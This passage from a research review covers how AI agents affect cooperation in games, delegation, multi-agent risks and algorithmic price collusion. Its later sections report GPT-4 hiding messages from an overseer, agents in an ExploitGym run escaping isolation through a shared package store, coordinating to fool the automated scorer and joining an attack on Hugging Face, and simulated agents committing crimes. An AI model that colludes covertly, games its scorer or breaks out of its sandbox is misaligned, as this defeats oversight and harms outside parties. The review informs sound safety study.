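In Willis and colleagues' simulations, imitation among 512 users led to mostly selfish assistants and low welfare in large groups. This result requires users to know roughly how well other people's assistants do and to care more about their own results than the group's. They say the simulation shows where imitation tends to lead, but not how quickly any real population would get there.

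People can learn which kind of agent serves them best, but only if they can tell the kinds apart. In three experiments with 975 people, Jiang (2025) studied how participants chose between human partners and bots. The bots were more prosocial than the humans, yet participants didn't prefer them when the partners' identities were hidden, because they attributed the bots' behaviour to humans and the humans' behaviour to bots. When the bots were labelled, participants chose them less often at first, but the bots gradually outcompeted the humans as participants learned how each type behaved.

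Selection favoured cooperative agents in Jiang's experiments and selfish ones in the large simulated groups. The results may differ because people choosing an agent as a partner want it to treat them well, but people choosing one as an assistant may profit if it treats others badly.

People also care about more than payoffs. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews an experiment with a collective risk dilemma, in which a group must reach a shared goal or risk a loss. Groups succeeded significantly more often when participants chose a ready-made agent or programmed one to play for them. But the gains were very unequal, and most participants said afterwards that they would rather play the game themselves. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) describes a similar reluctance in negotiations among several parties, where people's wish to keep control stopped groups from reaching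 outcomes better for everyone. A simulation in which users copy whatever has the highest payoff leaves out this reluctance, so it may overstate how quickly people would switch.

### People who play with language models

People often cooperate less with machines than with other people, a difference that researchers call the machine penalty. *Playing Against the Machine* cites an experiment in which people expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a person, but still cooperated with it less and felt less guilt about exploiting it.

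*Playing Against the Machine* tests whether conversation changes this. Its 234 participants each played seven repeated games, with an 80% chance of another round (δ = 0.8). With payoffs of T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0, the threat of permanent defection can sustain cooperation once δ reaches (37−30)/(37−17) = 0.35, well below the value used.

| Partner | Messages | Participants' cooperation rate |
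|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before the first round of each game | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85% |
| Another person | Before every round | About 77% |

A single exchange of messages produced almost all of the increase in cooperation, probably because GPT-5.2 was predictable. It cooperated in the first round of at least nine games out of ten and rarely defected first, so later messages were seldom needed to restore cooperation. When cooperation broke down, the person had almost always defected first.

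The difference between human and AI partners was only marginally significant, and it had faded by the last three games. The experiment therefore found no machine penalty among players who could exchange messages. It can't show whether there was a penalty without messages, because no participants played another person under that condition.

Participants seemed to use different strategies with the two kinds of partner. When they could talk before every round, the most common strategy against a person was Tit-for-Tat, at 40%. Against GPT-5.2 it was unconditional cooperation, also at 40%, compared with 15% against a person. Defections were so rare that the data can't clearly separate people who would never retaliate from people who never had cause to. If many people do stop watching for defection, a new version of the model that cooperates less could exploit them. Participants were also slow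 to punish. They kept nearly all their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats.

Other evidence suggests that conversation matters. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Rahwan and Hu (2024) tested selfish, cooperative and fair language model agents with 1,152 people and found that such agents can overcome the machine penalty in social dilemmas that allow communication. In an older experiment cited in *Playing Against the Machine*, even prewritten messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation between people and machines.

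People in a group may not react to a machine if they can't see what it does. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) placed 236 people in public goods groups of three humans and one simple program. They told some participants that the fourth member was human and others that it was an AI. In each of ten rounds, members received 100 tokens and chose how many to contribute. The experiment multiplied the total contribution by 1.5 and split it equally among the four members, so each token returned only 0.375 tokens to its contributor. Participants saw the group's total but not individual contributions.

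The label changed contributions by less than 5 tokens, if at all. People's contributions depended mainly on what they and their group had given in the previous round. The program's behaviour also made little difference, whether it contributed everything, contributed nothing or matched the group's average. But each of the six conditions had only about 40 people, in groups of three, so the experiment could easily have missed modest differences between these strategies.

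An AI system can also influence a dilemma without playing in it. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026), 1,283 people in small groups had AI assistants that tried to persuade them to contribute to a shared goal. The assistants tailored their arguments to how much each person valued others' payoffs. Contributions and group success rose, but the effect faded after the first few rounds. When the assistants instead offered people excuses for contributing less, the harm was larger and lasted much longer. One possible reason is that contributors who see their group fail have little incentive to try again.

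### Effects on later dealings between people

*Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) is the most direct test of whether contact with machines changes how people treat one another. In two experiments with 4,171 US adults, each participant played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a program. The researchers told some participants that it was a bot and others that it was a person. The program always cooperated, always defected, moved at random or played Tit-for-Tat. Each participant then played with a real person.

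In one experiment, people who believed they had played a bot cooperated less with a new partner than people who believed they had played a human. Their odds of cooperating (the chance of cooperating divided by the chance of defecting) were 0.48 times as high. That would reduce a 50% chance of cooperating to about 32%.

The odds of cooperating were also 3.1 times as high among people who had earlier played a program using Tit-for-Tat as among those whose program had moved at random. Harrell and Traeger found no sign that this effect depended on the label, so the odds ratios for label and behaviour can be multiplied. The odds would then be 0.48 × 3.1 ≈ 1.5 times as high for a person who had played a Tit-for-Tat bot as for someone who had played a supposed human moving at random. A bot that reciprocates may therefore leave people more cooperative than an erratic human partner does.

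In that experiment, each participant's new partner came from the same condition, so people who had both played bots met each other and may have reinforced each other's defection. The other experiment avoided this by pairing people regardless of condition. The figures also adjust for how much participants had cooperated with the program, which the label had already affected, so they don't measure the label's full effect.

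The bots were simple programs that couldn't hold a conversation, but there is some evidence that language models can have a similar effect. In *Collaborating with LLM-based Chatbots Can Reduce Prosociality* (2025), Pisch, Undorf and colleagues had 158 people solve a language task with either a person or a chatbot, and concluded that working with a chatbot can make people less prosocial afterwards. Mutzner and colleagues, however, found no difference in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma after their group game. Their AI was only one of three partners, and nobody could see its moves, so participants had less reason to react to it. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review of the wider literature, concludes that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen human cooperation.

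### Delegating decisions

People may treat someone differently because that person lets a model decide for them. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 3,552 people in which fairness, trust and cooperation in two-player games fell when ChatGPT made the partner's decisions. Payoffs did not fall when the delegation stayed hidden, which gives people a reason to conceal it.

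Delegation can also make it easier to behave badly. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people instruct machines to do tasks in which cheating paid. Participants requested more cheating when they could do so without telling the machine exactly what to do.

A problem with supervising agents through general instructions, which Willis and colleagues consider the natural form of human oversight, is that a user can ask for high earnings and benefit from conduct they never explicitly requested. In the experiments by Pal and colleagues, adding one sentence about maximising points made several models switch from cooperating to defecting.

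### The case for testing groups

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, argue that developers test models in isolation even though the models will increasingly interact. They distinguish three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people don't want them to.

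All three can occur even if each agent passes its own tests. Two assistants may serve their users faithfully and still end up in conflict because the users want different things. An error that is harmless in one agent can also grow as others act on it. Hammond and colleagues therefore call for tests and simulations of groups of agents, and for studies of how well these match real use.

Testing groups of models is difficult in practice because there are so many possible groups. Testing ten models separately takes ten tests, but the same ten can form 715 different groups of four if a model may appear more than once. An eleventh model adds another 286. Testers can cover only a small share of these combinations, and each new release makes some of the results outdated.

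Research on machine culture, which studies how AI systems change what people learn from one another, gives another reason to study whole populations as well as single models. If many people ask the same assistant whether a friend was right to refuse a favour, its way of judging could become common. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* collected judgments from 21 models on more than 40,000 invented decisions, and used a mathematical model to study how much people would help one another if everyone adopted a given model's standards. A judgment that seems reasonable in one conversation could encourage free-riding when everyone applies it. However, the study assumes that people adopt these standards and doesn't measure whether they do.

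### When cooperation harms outsiders

In most of the experiments, cooperation is good because only the players are affected. Pricing also affects customers. Suppose two petrol stations each choose a high or a low price and earn the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, with the high price as the cooperative move. The figures for customers are invented for illustration.

| Prices | Both stations together | Customers | Everyone |
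|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| One high, one low | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Both low | 2 | 10 | 12 |

If both stations charge the high price, they gain 4 points and their customers lose 6. A study that counted only the players' payoffs would score this as perfect cooperation. Reciprocity sustains the high price, because each station knows that if it cuts its price today, its rival will do the same tomorrow. In the simulated market that Anagnou and Salge discuss, pricing algorithms learned to retaliate against price cuts without being instructed to.

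Something similar may have happened in Germany, where many petrol stations began using pricing algorithms, far simpler than language models, in 2017. According to Hammond and colleagues, stations' margins over wholesale prices rose by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% in non-monopoly markets as a whole. A 28% rise would turn a margin of 10 cents a litre into 12.8 cents, so the price at the pump would rise by much less than 28%. Hammond and colleagues regard the higher margins as strong evidence that the algorithms adapted to collude.

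Language models could also collude through messages that look innocent. In one experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model 26% of the time without an equally capable overseer noticing, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. This matters for safety as well as for markets, because some methods of controlling AI systems use one model to check another and fail if the two collude. Training or selecting agents to be more cooperative could therefore make some risks worse while reducing others.

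### What the games leave out

Human societies rarely rely on retaliation alone to settle such dilemmas. They also have laws and contracts, which can change the payoffs directly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, a fine of more than 2 points for each defection makes cooperation the better move whatever the other player does, even in a single round. This works only if someone can detect the defection and collect the fine. Hammond and colleagues point out that the law on AI agents' contracts, and on liability for the harm agents cause, is still underdeveloped. Collusion is particularly difficult because it may be hard to attribute intent to a pricing algorithm.

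Those who run a system can also redesign it. According to Anagnou and Salge, an exchange could end the race for speed among trading firms by holding frequent auctions instead of allowing continuous trading. In the example of the 100 assistants, the owner could answer at most 10 requests a minute from each account. The owner would need to know which requests come from the same user, since someone with five accounts would get five times the limit.

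Communication doesn't always help outsiders. It raised cooperation between people and GPT-5.2, but it can help sellers agree on high prices just as easily.

Human supervision can moderate agents' behaviour. In *Choose Your Agent*, people who received an AI's proposals or coaching often ignored them or changed them into more cautious offers. *Choose Your Agent* calls this a human filter. The filter can stop a proposal that makes sense in theory but would offend the other side, though it also blocks some that would have benefited everyone. It works only if people have time to review each proposal, which they would not have with thousands of automatic requests a minute.

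### Agents outside the games

Some evidence comes from a real incident in which the agents were not playing a game. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

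Many of these agents had impossible tasks, and they worked together on ways to fool the automated scorer. Some risked their own tasks to run experiments. For example, several volunteered to take down the program they were supposed to attack, to test whether an easier version would load in its place. If the test failed, the agent would almost certainly fail its task, but the others would learn from it. This has the structure of a public goods game, since one agent takes the risk and all of them can use the result.

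Agents that sacrificed their own tasks for an experiment often gave up less than it appears. Suppose an agent has a chance q of passing its task, and its experiment would end that chance but raise each of N other agents' chances by r. The group gains if Nr is greater than q. With 500 other agents and an increase of 0.1 percentage points each, Nr is 0.5, so the group gains if the agent's own chance was below one half. An agent with no hope of passing gives up nothing. Recruiters on the message board looked for agents with little budget left, and told one that it had no score to lose because it had already seen a forbidden answer. These cases are therefore weaker evidence of self-sacrifice than an agent giving up a task it expected to complete.

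i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026) describes an agent that doubted whether to give up its remaining time until others persuaded it. The article also gives three possible explanations from Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University. Models trained to be agreeable may give in to pressure, they may imitate the self-sacrifice in human writing, or their training may have rewarded success as a group. Rubin presents these as hypotheses. Testing them would require putting the same models in similar situations while varying the pressure, the agents' chances of success and the way they were trained.

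The incident shows that agents can start cooperating even when no researcher has designed payoffs for the purpose and their developer has tried to keep them apart. In this case, their cooperation also harmed an outsider. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined it, although agents recognised that it was outside their task. But METR examined only agents that had used the board, so these figures don't show how most agents would behave. The investigators also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

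Long-running simulated worlds fall somewhere between this incident and the games. In September 2026, Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* described Emergence World, in which an AI company lets agents interact for weeks or months in more than 40 virtual environments with live news and weather. Some agents went on crime sprees, and the researchers believe they did so because they had time to develop distinct personalities.

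Longer runs also give rare behaviour more chances to appear. An agent with a 1% chance of committing a crime each day has a 7% chance of committing at least one within a week and a 60% chance within 90 days, even if its character never changes. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare how often agents commit crimes early and late in a run.
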